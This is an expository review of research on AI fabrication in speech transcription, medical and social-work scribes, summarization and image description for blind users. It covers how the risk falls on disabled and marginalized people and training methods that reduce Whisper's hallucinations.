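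An article's introduction can contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. If only the introduction names a town, training still rewards the model for naming one. The model cannot find the right town in the source, so it learns to supply a likely one. Whisper probably learned to thank viewers in much the same way, from subtitles that did not match the audio.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that one analysis of three summarization systems found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries from leading models. A summary could contain a lot of hallucinated content and still score well on ROUGE, the usual measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

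Maynez and colleagues concluded that datasets with longer summaries must have the problem too, because longer texts are harder to write. That does not follow if the introductory sentences were a main cause, since other datasets may have more faithful summaries.

Most summarizers are now general language models that follow a prompt, so no single set of article and summary pairs shapes them as strongly. Some developers now also create training pairs in reverse. *MedSynth* (2025) gave a language model a finished medical note and had it write a conversation that could have led to it. The prompt required the conversation to include everything in the note and the doctor to say the examination results aloud.

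If the model follows that prompt, the conversation includes everything in the note. But this makes the conversations more complete than real ones, because doctors don't say every finding aloud. A summarizer trained only on such pairs might have few examples in which the conversation leaves part of the template empty, just as speech recognizers are rarely trained on silence paired with an empty transcript. The summarizer could therefore learn to fill every section, though nobody appears to have tested this.

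### No context, some context and enough context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, is the most systematic comparison of incomplete and complete sources, although it concerns questions rather than summaries. It covers *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer.

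A document can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant but does not name the laboratory.

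People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents. The documents were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient | Wrong answers, insufficient | Declined, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
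| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude gave far more wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers in each group, so its rate barely changed. When the documents were insufficient, it also answered 23.1% of the questions correctly, from memory, by inference or by luck. Such answers are useful to someone who wants a fact about the world, but a correct guess about a patient still has no support in the record. Counting these correct answers, GPT-4o went beyond the documents on 38.5% of those questions.

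Incomplete documents may even lead to more errors than no documents. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones, possibly because a passage on the right subject makes an answer seem available. But the 10.2% covers all the questions in a dataset, while the 66.1% covers only those with insufficient documents, which were probably harder. The true effect is therefore likely to be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

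Joren and colleagues also found that models declined fewer questions when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that drop is desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested summarization more directly by asking models to summarize what a set of documents contained about a particular topic. When the documents contained nothing about it, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. These models are now old, but the test shows that summarizers can fabricate when the source contains nothing relevant.

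Fabrication was also more likely towards the end of the summaries. This is only weak evidence that models fabricate to reach an expected length after running out of real material, because the same pattern would appear if they simply became less accurate as they wrote.

### AI notes of medical visits

An *ambient scribe* is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which a clinician is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. The consultations were recordings and scripts with no real patients. Scribe A received transcripts, and the other two heard replayed audio.

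The team used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors and then told two models to reject any finding they could reasonably dispute. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings in a sample, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also judged every rejected finding they saw, 13 in all, to be a real error, so the strict count probably misses many.

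The findings include omissions and misunderstandings as well as fabrications. The table lists probable causes for some of the clearest examples, inferred from what the consultation contained and whether the scribe worked from audio.

| The note | The consultation | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scribes B and C: physical examination findings | A telephone call with no examination | Missing information, with a section to fill |
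| Scribe A: the patient is female | Nobody stated the patient's sex | Missing information |
| Scribe B: an aspirin allergy | The patient's answer was inaudible | Missing information, or a guess from faint sound |
| Scribe C: a patient called "Gemzar", a cancer drug | The name was inaudible | Mishearing or invention |
| Scribe C: takes nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | The patient takes ibuprofen | Probably mishearing |
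| Scribe A: thumb splint applied | The doctor suggested one, then chose a wrist brace | Misunderstanding |
| Scribe C: heart tracing done today | The patient still had to arrange it | Misunderstanding |

The telephone consultations closely resemble the cough example. The search returned 42 findings of this kind from ten consultations, but only about 13 were distinct errors, because it could flag the same error several times. The scribes usually recorded the patient's descriptions as the doctor's observations. In one call the doctor said aloud that an examination was not possible, but Scribe C still described a rash under "physical examination". Missing information alone cannot explain that error, because the doctor's statement was part of the scribe's input.

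Scribe A did not invent any examinations in phone consultations. Its use of transcripts is unlikely to be the reason, since mishearing a call would not lead a scribe to report an examination. Its templates may have prompted the model less strongly to report one. Fox and colleagues did not know which of the other consultations were remote, so they could not calculate how often scribes invent examinations in phone consultations.

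Invented names and sexes were more common, with 93 findings and about 49 distinct errors. Together with the telephone examinations, they make up 22% of all findings. The test probably inflates that share because the scribes had no patient record, which many clinics would supply. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Scribe A's overall error count was similar with both templates, averaging 0.447 findings per note with one and 0.461 with the other. This is some evidence against a large template effect, though the count combines all kinds of error and both templates may have required much the same information.

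Reviewers' standards affect the reported error rate far more. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict review found errors in 27.8%. When the team told one of the same models to apply the standard of an informal check before signing, the rate rose to 96.5%.

Researchers also disagree about whether inferences count as hallucinations. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) accepts conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the conversation, but counts any test or procedure that nobody mentioned as a hallucination. An examination that a model invents for a phone call is therefore a hallucination even under this more lenient definition.

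*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations during an outpatient trial. These included drug allergies, weight, blood pressure and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Medical forms often have fields for these details, which suggests that the expected format of a note contributed to the errors. However, the survey relied on what staff noticed and remembered, so it cannot rule out mishearing.

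Hallucination rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. If those sentences were spread at random, a 20-sentence note would still have about a one in four chance of containing at least one.

### Social work records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, about AI transcription tools. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) explains that these tools summarize assessment meetings into standard templates, which could create the same pressure as a SOAP note.

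The most serious invention was a statement that a client had suicidal thoughts. According to BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the social worker said the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. The worker corrected the record before filing it. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) reports that the error appeared when the tool wrote a summary. This suggests that the summarizer introduced the error, and a template with a heading for risk could have encouraged it. But nobody has published the recording, transcript or template, so it could also have been a transcription error.

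The other problems have less to do with missing information. Social workers described "gibberish" around names, which is probably a transcription error. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a researcher from the institute described records that focused on the weather or someone's pets instead of the parents' intense arguments at home, which were distressing the child. If people did talk about those things, the records show poor selection rather than fabrication.

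The researcher also said that nobody knows how often these errors occur, because councils mostly measure the time the tools save. Some social workers check a record in two minutes, while others go through it line by line and save no time.

### When there is too much material

Some results instead link errors to longer or more complicated sources. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found that giving a model more documents also brings in more irrelevant information, which makes its answers worse. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI scribes, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% reported more for patients with complex medical histories.

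Both results concern errors in general, many of which may be mix-ups rather than inventions. In one consultation audited by Fox and colleagues, Scribe C assigned illnesses to the wrong relatives in 18 findings, for example by attributing a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. That mistake is possible only when a conversation mentions several relatives. Belem and colleagues also used plentiful documents, yet on average up to 75% of the content of the models' summaries was hallucinated.

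The length of a source therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is thin. An hour-long consultation may never mention allergies, and a two-minute call may cover everything its note needs. A better test would remove only one topic from a transcript and count how often a scribe still fills in the matching section. Usman's support tickets come close to this, but nobody seems to have published such a test of a commercial medical scribe.

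## Whether disabled and marginalized people bear more of the risk

Even if disabled people receive more fabricated text than others, they do not necessarily bear more of the risk. An invented sentence does little damage if the reader spots it at once. Conversely, a model can fabricate equally often for everyone and still harm one group more, if people in that group have no way to check. The claim of unequal risk has four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

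- input: how often a group's recordings, photographs or documents are sparse, degraded or atypical
- fabrication: how often the model invents text on such inputs, compared with similar inputs from other people
- noticing: how often the person finds the error
- cost: what an unnoticed error leads to

For one group, the expected cost per use is

R = Σₖ sₖ fₖ (1 − nₖ) cₖ

where k runs over the kinds of input, sₖ is the share of the group's inputs that are of that kind, fₖ is the fabrication rate, nₖ is the chance of noticing and cₖ is the average cost of an unnoticed fabrication. Suppose nearly all fabrication happens in recordings with long pauses. If one group makes 1.5 times as many of these recordings, the recognizer invents text in them 1.5 times as often, and people in the group miss twice as many of the errors, then the group bears 4.5 times the risk. Extra caution would reduce that figure,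 although the formula leaves out the effort of checking.

### Which parts researchers have measured

| | Speakers with aphasia | Blind photographers | People named in damaged archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Measured against a control group | Measured, but not against sighted people | Described, not compared |
| Fabrication | Measured on Whisper in 2023 | Mostly measured as accuracy | Examples only |
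| Noticing | Inferred | Measured in small studies | Inferred |
| Cost | Inferred from the invented text | Reported by users | Inferred |

The evidence linking input to fabrication is most complete for aphasia. Speakers with aphasia paused more than the control group, and Whisper fabricated text in more of their segments (1.7% compared with 1.2%). Pauses explain only part of this gap. Lin and colleagues point out that software that splits recordings often treats a long pause as the end of a turn and cuts the speaker off. Koenecke's team found that Whisper fabricated more when a recording was cut off mid-sentence, so the splitting software could widen the gap, but this is an inference. Aphasia can also impair reading, which would make a transcript harder to check.

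A model has no information about who took a photograph, so it would describe an equally blurred picture the same way whether a blind or a sighted person took it. Any difference in risk therefore has to come from how often blind people's pictures are poor, whether they can notice the model's errors, or how much harm those errors do. The share of poor pictures is high. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) sampled 600 questions from VizWiz and found that 230 could not be answered from the picture. Garg and colleagues cite a study of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages, only 46% of which were legible. Neither figure is compared with one for sighted people, and VizWiz is old enough that better camera guidance may have reduced the share of poor pictures since.

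The evidence from archives is the thinnest. The examples of names added to Uruguay's police lists do not show whether errors affected some people's names more than others'. The risk is unequal mainly because the people who appear in such files are those the regime watched.

### How many errors blind people notice

The claim that blind people catch about half of a system's errors comes from a small experiment. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, gave 12 blind and low-vision people a phone app and 15 household products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants photographed each product, heard the app's answer and judged whether it was right, then went through all the products again. The app was wrong in about seven of the 30 attempts. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors, and they did no better the second time.

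The participants had some advantages over someone at home with an unknown can. They knew which 15 products to expect, and the app returned "Don't know" when its confidence was low. But two cans of the same size feel identical. The app could only choose from a fixed set of labels, so every error was a misrecognition rather than a fabrication. Fabrications might be easier to catch than these errors if they are absurd, but harder if they are plausible details in an otherwise correct description.

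Chen and colleagues tested longer descriptions by giving fifteen blind and low-vision people up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that were wrong, speculative or opinion. Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture when they had a single description and 2.62 when they had a summary of how nine descriptions from three models agreed and differed. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with the single description to 3.93 with the summary.

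Nine descriptions also contain more false claims than one, so some of that increase comes from having more errors to find. The reasons people gave for flagging claims are more informative than the increase, because with a single description, 13 of the 24 claims were flagged for missing details. Missing detail is a poor sign of fabrication, which usually adds detail.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* compares how blind and sighted people rated answers from Google's Gemini, GPT-4V and human experts. Sighted raters, who could see the photographs, marked Gemini's answers well below the others because Gemini's contained incorrect information. Blind raters found all three sources about equally plausible, averaging 0.84 out of 1. The comparison is partial because the questions differed slightly, with sighted raters judging correctness and blind raters judging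 plausibility. In interviews, blind raters said that expressions of uncertainty lowered their trust, so they trusted GPT-4V and the experts less for saying that a picture was unclear. A model that guesses confidently could therefore seem more reliable than one that expresses uncertainty.

Daily use shows a similar gap between trust and accuracy. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, although more than a fifth of its answers to their follow-up questions were at least partly wrong. They gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of 446 diary entries, typically after acting on an answer or asking someone sighted. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mold. The app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mold.

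Blind people have developed many ways of checking without sight. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), they described shaking tins, feeling packages and comparing apps. One person knew Be My AI was wrong about a familiar bar because it listed tequilas the bar didn't sell. They suspected the AI had seen one tequila and made up another beside it. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scanned a tin's barcode, then checked whether the AI also said the tin contained beans. *More Than Just Access* (2026) reports that someone caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject.

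Most of these methods work best when the user already has a good idea of the answer and so needs the app least. Asking a sighted person is more dependable, but over half of the respondents in Garg and colleagues' survey rarely or never did so when identifying products.

### Captions and deaf readers

A hearing person can check a caption against the sound. Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher who directs the Technology Access Program at Gallaudet University, told the Associated Press that deaf and hard-of-hearing people cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". This argument is strong, but it rests on how captions work rather than on measurements.

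Vogler's own group later came closer to one. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people to rate captions on clips from live television. Ratings of the broadcasters' captions fell as word error rate rose (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation was much weaker for captions from a speech recognizer (−0.39).

That would be expected if viewers overlook a recognizer's fluent mistakes. But the recognizer's captions also had far fewer word errors, and if most clips have low error rates, there is less variation for the ratings to correlate with. Word error rate also counts human captioners' harmless rephrasing as errors. The study asked people to rate the quality of the captions, not to find the errors, so it does not show how many fabrications deaf viewers miss.

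The clearest comparison with hearing people concerns deepfakes. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) asked people to tell real videos from manipulated ones. In the judgments they were confident about, deaf participants mistook 68.2% of the fakes for real videos when only the sound was fake, compared with 3.6% for hearing participants. The estimate for deaf participants is uncertain (47 to 84%), but even the low end is far above the hearing participants' rate. Spotting a cloned voice is a different task from spotting an invented caption, though in both cases the evidence is in a sound the person cannot hear well or at all.

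Captions could mark the words to which the speech recognizer assigns low confidence. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) cites research in which hard-of-hearing people were more open to this than deaf people, some of whom disliked it. This marking would also miss many fabrications, because Whisper often assigns high confidence to text it invents.

### What an unnoticed error costs

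Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using Nabla's Whisper-based tool to write up patient visits. Nabla estimated that the tool had already transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

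The article shows how many people could be affected, but not how many were. Nabla had trained its version further on medical language, so error rates for ordinary Whisper may not apply to it. Some of the most striking figures come from individual users, such as a developer who found fabrications in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Those figures count transcripts that contain a fabrication, so they reveal little about the rate per sentence. The article identifies no patient harmed by a fabrication and notes that medical confidentiality makes such cases hard to find. It also does not compare patients with and without speech disabilities.

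Nabla's tool erased the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor who approves a note after the recording is gone can check it only against memory. Anyone who reads the note later, much like a deaf person reading captions, cannot check the text against the audio.

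OpenAI has since released newer transcription models and will soon shut down its hosted version of Whisper, but hospitals and suppliers can still run their own copies. Fox and colleagues audited commercial scribes in 2026 and found that AI-written notes were still unreliable. The audit used no real patients, so it provides no evidence about injuries either.

Most of the evidence on harm to blind people comes from their own accounts. One of Garg and colleagues' respondents used an app that identified a tin of pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. Another used an app that gave medicine names completely different from those on the packets. A third noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish and called the pharmacy. These may have been misreadings rather than fabrications, but the consequences would be the same. More than 45% of respondents said they would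 mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

The same error can also harm some people more than others. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026), in *Unheard in the Digital Age*, argue that listeners already tend to judge people with atypical speech as less competent, and that a garbled transcript adds to the disadvantage. They cite an experiment with 108 people in which a voice assistant's frequent errors lowered the self-esteem of Black participants but not of white ones. The experiment is a rare measurement of unequal harm, although it concerns recognition errors in general.

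### Discrimination law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 restricts selection criteria that screen out disabled people and requires hospitals to communicate effectively with deaf patients. An employer that scores interviews from faulty transcripts could therefore face a claim, as could a hospital that relies on captions containing invented sentences. The claim against the hospital would not depend on a statistical gap between groups, because the hospital must communicate effectively with each deaf patient.

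In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others. The order did not repeal the Act, and individuals can still sue. They would probably need evidence about the product actually used, but the AphasiaBank comparisons cover Whisper as it was in 2023.

### Whose details the model falls back on

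When the input does not settle the answer, a model's prior determines what it invents, and the prior may favor the majority. In June 2020, users of PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one, gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. PULSE searches the output of a face generator for a sharp face that would match the input if shrunk. Many faces can match so few pixels, and the generator's training photographs probably showed mostly white people.

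How the program chooses among possible answers also matters. Suppose that, of 1,000 illegible entries, 900 contain a common name and 100 contain a rare one, and nothing on the page shows which are which.

| Rule | Common name correct | Rare name correct | Total correct | Rare name's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the likelier name | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 900 | 0% |
| Sample in proportion to the prior | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 820 | 10% |
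| Choose each name half the time | 450 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 500 | 50% |

Always writing the likelier name gives the most correct entries but removes the rare name completely. Sampling keeps the rare name's share at 10%, because 90 entries change in each direction. But a person with the rare name still has a 90% chance of an error, compared with 10% for a person with the common one. Choosing each name half the time gives both people a 50% chance of an error, but produces far more errors overall.

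*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) showed that, for images, sampling keeps each group's share right without anyone defining the groups in advance, whereas equalizing accuracy between groups depends on how the groups are defined. For example, a method can treat Asians as a whole fairly and still treat South Asians unfairly.

Sampling suits a program that makes illustrations better than one that makes records. A sampled face of the right ethnicity is still not that of the person in the photograph, and a program that samples a name still accuses or omits someone at random. Marking the entry as illegible avoids both errors.

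Errors that blind users report are consistent with models defaulting to the majority case. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a crowned female dancer from Cambodian tradition, and Seeing AI described her as an animal. Another participant found that the app seemed to read the Arabic in an English-Arabic Quran as random letters. Both errors were misreadings of visible content, and the study did not count how often such errors occur.

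The fallback does not always favor the majority, though. When a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", Whisper added that they "were Black". Writers often mention a person's race only when they don't regard it as the default, so a model's prior reflects what people write down rather than who is in the population. A model can therefore stereotype marginalized people instead of leaving them out.

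### Objections

One objection is that the measured gap is small. At the 2023 rates, and assuming errors are independent, a speaker with aphasia who dictates 50 segments has about a 58% chance of at least one fabrication, compared with 45% for a control speaker. Both groups therefore share most of the risk. The gap in harm could be considerably wider if people with aphasia notice fewer fabrications or are harmed more by each one, but nobody has shown how much wider.

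Many of the studies also lack a comparison group. This hardly matters for a tin in someone's hand, since a sighted person can usually read the label. It matters more for recordings and documents that nobody goes back to check. Hong and Kacorri cite earlier research in which people missed more than half of a speech recognizer's errors when they had no visual cues. This suggests the difficulty depends on how people can check the output as well as on who they are.

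The evidence on fabrication depends on an old version of Whisper, which is a serious weakness because later updates removed most of the errors that Koenecke's team had found. But users may not get better at noticing errors as the models improve. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, users rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5. With GPT-4o, the rating was 4.13. If people check less as they grow more satisfied, they are more likely to miss each remaining error.

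An imperfect tool may be much better than none. One participant in the diary study asked about the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him begin to make sense of them, and he thought such access could be "really life-changing". More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents mostly preferred AI to human help when personal privacy mattered most. Speed matters too. Thompson and colleagues' participants said they understood more with machine captions two seconds behind the sound than with television captions at their usual delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds.

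These benefits are a good reason to keep the tools, but they do not require the tools to invent answers. The benefits also do not always go to the person at risk. A blind person who uses an app gets both its help and its errors, and can decide which tasks to trust it with. A patient, by contrast, may have no say in which program writes the medical record, and someone whose name a model adds to a police list may never learn that the transcript exists.

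## Changes to training that reduce fabrication

Someone who never sees a transcript can't correct it, so the best protection is a model that fabricates less. Training data seldom pair silence with an empty transcript or a blank picture with a refusal, so several teams have added such examples. This usually reduces fabrication sharply, but the model may then also ignore real speech or refuse to describe a usable photograph. Returning nothing or declining to answer when the input supports an answer is called false abstention.

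### Training on noise with empty transcripts

Wang and colleagues trained the whole decoder of Whisper large-v3 on 105 hours of music and noise, with every clip paired with an empty transcript. The fabrication rate on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of city sounds, fell from 99.97% to 0.01%. But the word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%, which is what a recognizer scores if it never writes anything. Because the new training data contained no speech, an empty transcript was always right, and the decoder could produce one without using the audio.

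Their method, Calm-Whisper, changes much less of the network. Each decoder layer has 20 self-attention heads, components that gather information from the text written so far. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer cut fabrication to 24.10% but raised the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 2.12% to 3.57%. The team then switched the heads back on and trained only those three on the noise. After five passes through the data, fabrication fell to 15.51% and the word error rate was 2.19%. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

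These heads process the text rather than the audio, which fits the idea that fabrication comes from learned language patterns. But their effects are not additive, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more fabrication than switching off head 1 alone.

The 15.51% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the heads and the number of passes using the same city sounds they report the result on. They checked accuracy only on audiobooks, so it is unclear whether Calm-Whisper still accurately transcribes people who speak softly, slur or hesitate.

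Zolkepli tested two Malay versions of Whisper whose developer, Mesolitica, had included non-speech audio in the training data. To check that the models could still transcribe speech, he used synthetic recordings in 83 languages of phrases that Whisper often fabricates, such as "thank you for watching". The models should transcribe the phrases in this test because a voice actually says them.

| Model | Words on near-silence | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
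|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% |

The Malay version of turbo wrote the least text when given noise, but it also missed most of the spoken phrases and returned nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a voice repeated the same word or sound. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to write less in general instead of learning to detect silence. One result directly supports this conclusion. When he added two seconds of room noise to each end of the same spoken phrases, the Malay version's recovery rate fell from 41.1% to 35.4%, while large-v3's fell from 69.8% to 68.5%.

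Training on Malay explains some of the damage, though. Most of the test phrases are in other languages, and both Malay versions became almost useless in most of them. Learning to output nothing can't explain why the Malay version of large-v2 recovered even fewer phrases than the Malay version of turbo, because it wrote words on noise far more often.

### Why a model can learn to say less

Bayes' rule shows how training on empty transcripts could make a decoder drop real speech. In one of Zolkepli's own experiments, 77% of the training clips had an empty transcript. If the decoder adopts that as its prior, it will write something only when the audio is more than 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, times as probable given speech as given no speech. A clear voice easily exceeds that ratio, but a faint or unusual one might reach only two, and the decoder would then drop it.

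If "thank you for watching" is always wrong in the new training data, a model can also reduce its errors by never writing the phrase, whatever the audio contains. This shortcut is easier to learn than the difference between a voice and a hum.

Dropping repeated speech could hurt people who stutter. In a survey for *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), they said that voice assistants cut them off and that dictation software made errors when they repeated or stretched sounds. According to *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), that study found that a commercial-grade recognizer cut off people who stutter 23.8% of the time. Zolkepli did not test the Malay models on people who stutter. The clips in his test repeat a sound an exact number of times, and real stuttering is much less regular.

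### Adding recordings in which the phrases are real

Zolkepli's remedy is to train the model both on clips without speech, such as music, and on clips in which someone says the phrases that Whisper tends to fabricate. To make the spoken clips, he took phrases that Whisper was known to have fabricated at least twice and used text-to-speech software to produce 22,845 clips of them. Because a phrase like "Thank you for watching" is sometimes the correct transcript, the model can't learn simply to never write it and has to learn to tell from the audio whether it was spoken.

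He trained 66 versions of large-v3 in 33 matched pairs. Both versions in a pair had the same settings and the same noise, Malay speech and repeated speech, but only one had the spoken phrases.

| Measure | Pairs in which the spoken phrases helped | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Words on real recordings without speech | 31 of 33 | −11.8 points |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 32 of 33 | +18.6 points |
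| Character error rate across 58 languages | 31 of 33 | −10.7 points |

Each version trained on 16,000 clips. About 12,300 of these were empty in the versions without spoken phrases, compared with about 7,600 in the versions with them. The versions with phrases usually fabricated less despite having fewer examples of silence, so the contrast seems to matter more than the number of empty clips. The experiment can't show whether the phrases themselves matter, since any added speech would also have lowered the share of empty clips. A third set of models with 22,845 clips of ordinary speech would settle this.

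The model that Zolkepli considers the best improved on large-v3 in three ways and got worse in two.

| Measure | Whisper large-v3 | Best new model |
|---|---|---|
| Words on near-silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

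The first row is less precise than it looks, because it describes a fall from 26 clips to one, out of 42. This model's word error rate is also slightly above the 4.0% limit Zolkepli set for English accuracy, so its pair is not among the 30 in which he found that the spoken phrases always reduced fabrication. In this pair, the phrases increased fabrication. The version without them wrote words on only 15.0% of the real recordings, though it also recovered just 51.1% of the spoken phrases. Among the pairs within the limit, the lowest fabrication rate on the real recordings was 61.1%. A developer who cannot give up any English accuracy should expect a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

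All the new models were worse than large-v3 across the 58 languages, even when their English was as good as before. An English-only test would have missed this decline, which affects people whose languages already get little attention from developers. Zolkepli trained each model only briefly and suggests that longer training might reduce the decline.

The spoken phrases in both the training and the test are synthetic, so some of the gain in recovery may come from familiarity with the artificial voices. None of the recordings imitates a telephone line. Some of the training labels may also be wrong. Going by the clip counts in the paper, at least 3,300 of the training clips with an empty transcript came from company earnings calls, which consist mostly of people talking. If those clips contain speech, the training pushed the models to ignore some of it.

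No version deleted more than 0.6% of the repeated-speech clips, with or without the spoken phrases, probably because all of them had trained on 2,514 clips of repeated speech with exact transcripts. A modest number of examples may be enough to protect a way of speaking that would otherwise be at risk of deletion.

The results also depended on which parts of the network Zolkepli trained. Models in which he adjusted only the attention layers still wrote words on 76 to 91% of the real recordings, even when the training data included the spoken phrases. Training the feed-forward layers as well lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons. This appears to conflict with the results of Calm-Whisper, which trained only attention heads. However, the two studies used different test recordings, and Calm-Whisper went through its training data five times, while Zolkepli's models with spoken phrases saw about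 a quarter of theirs.

### A test on speakers with aphasia

*CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) trained Whisper large-v2 to transcribe everything a person says, including "uh", repeated words and false starts, which gives the model practice with hesitant speech. Only 1% of the training examples were noise with an empty transcript, which keeps the model's prior for outputting nothing low. The training also mixed background noise and other voices into the speech so that the model would learn to follow the main speaker.

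They then ran it on the AphasiaBank recordings on which Koenecke and colleagues had found Whisper's fabrications. It produced no harmful fabrications but got stuck repeating text on ten recordings.

This is the most relevant test of any of these methods, but it is weak evidence that the training was responsible. Koenecke's team had selected the recordings because an earlier Whisper failed on them, so almost any change to the model could look like an improvement. OpenAI's own update in late 2023 had already removed most of the failures. Wagner and colleagues report no new run of the unmodified model for comparison. They also give no word error rate for these recordings, so the model may have left out some of what people said. Zolkepli also collected 187 aphasia clips but gives no separate result for them.

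### Further training on atypical speech

Another approach is to train a recognizer on the kind of speech it gets wrong. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, did this for one German speaker whose dysarthria came from a brain disease. Whisper large-v3's word error rate fell from 128.4% to 15.8% after training on 1.4 hours of the speaker's speech, and to 9.7% after training on nearly 100 hours.

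They did not count fabrications, but the error rates put limits on them. Substitutions and deletions together cannot outnumber the words spoken, so

I / N ≥ WER − 1

where I is the number of inserted words and N the number spoken. Before training, Whisper must have inserted at least 28.4 words for every 100 spoken. Afterwards it can have inserted at most 9.7, so insertions fell by about two thirds or more. Some of them were probably loops or misheard sounds rather than inventions.

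Such a calculation works only when the first error rate is above 100%. *AS-ASR* (2025) reports that training the smallest Whisper model on aphasic speech cut its word error rate from 75.5% to 45.4%, but we can't calculate a useful limit on fabrication from those rates. Moure and colleagues used training to cut Voxtral-Small's rate on dysarthric speech from 13.9% to 6.7%, but they counted hallucinations only before the training. They warn of "hallucinated correction", in which a model makes someone's speech more fluent and changes its meaning. A lower error rate doesn't rule that out. Davudova and colleagues found that a trained model turned "comg" into "comb".

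Further training can also make fabrication worse. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), a small amount of further training raised Whisper's word error rate above the original 29.7%. The number of inserted words also rose, almost always because the model hallucinated more. These recordings were not of disabled speakers, and no study appears to have counted fabrications in atypical speech both before and after training a model on such speech.

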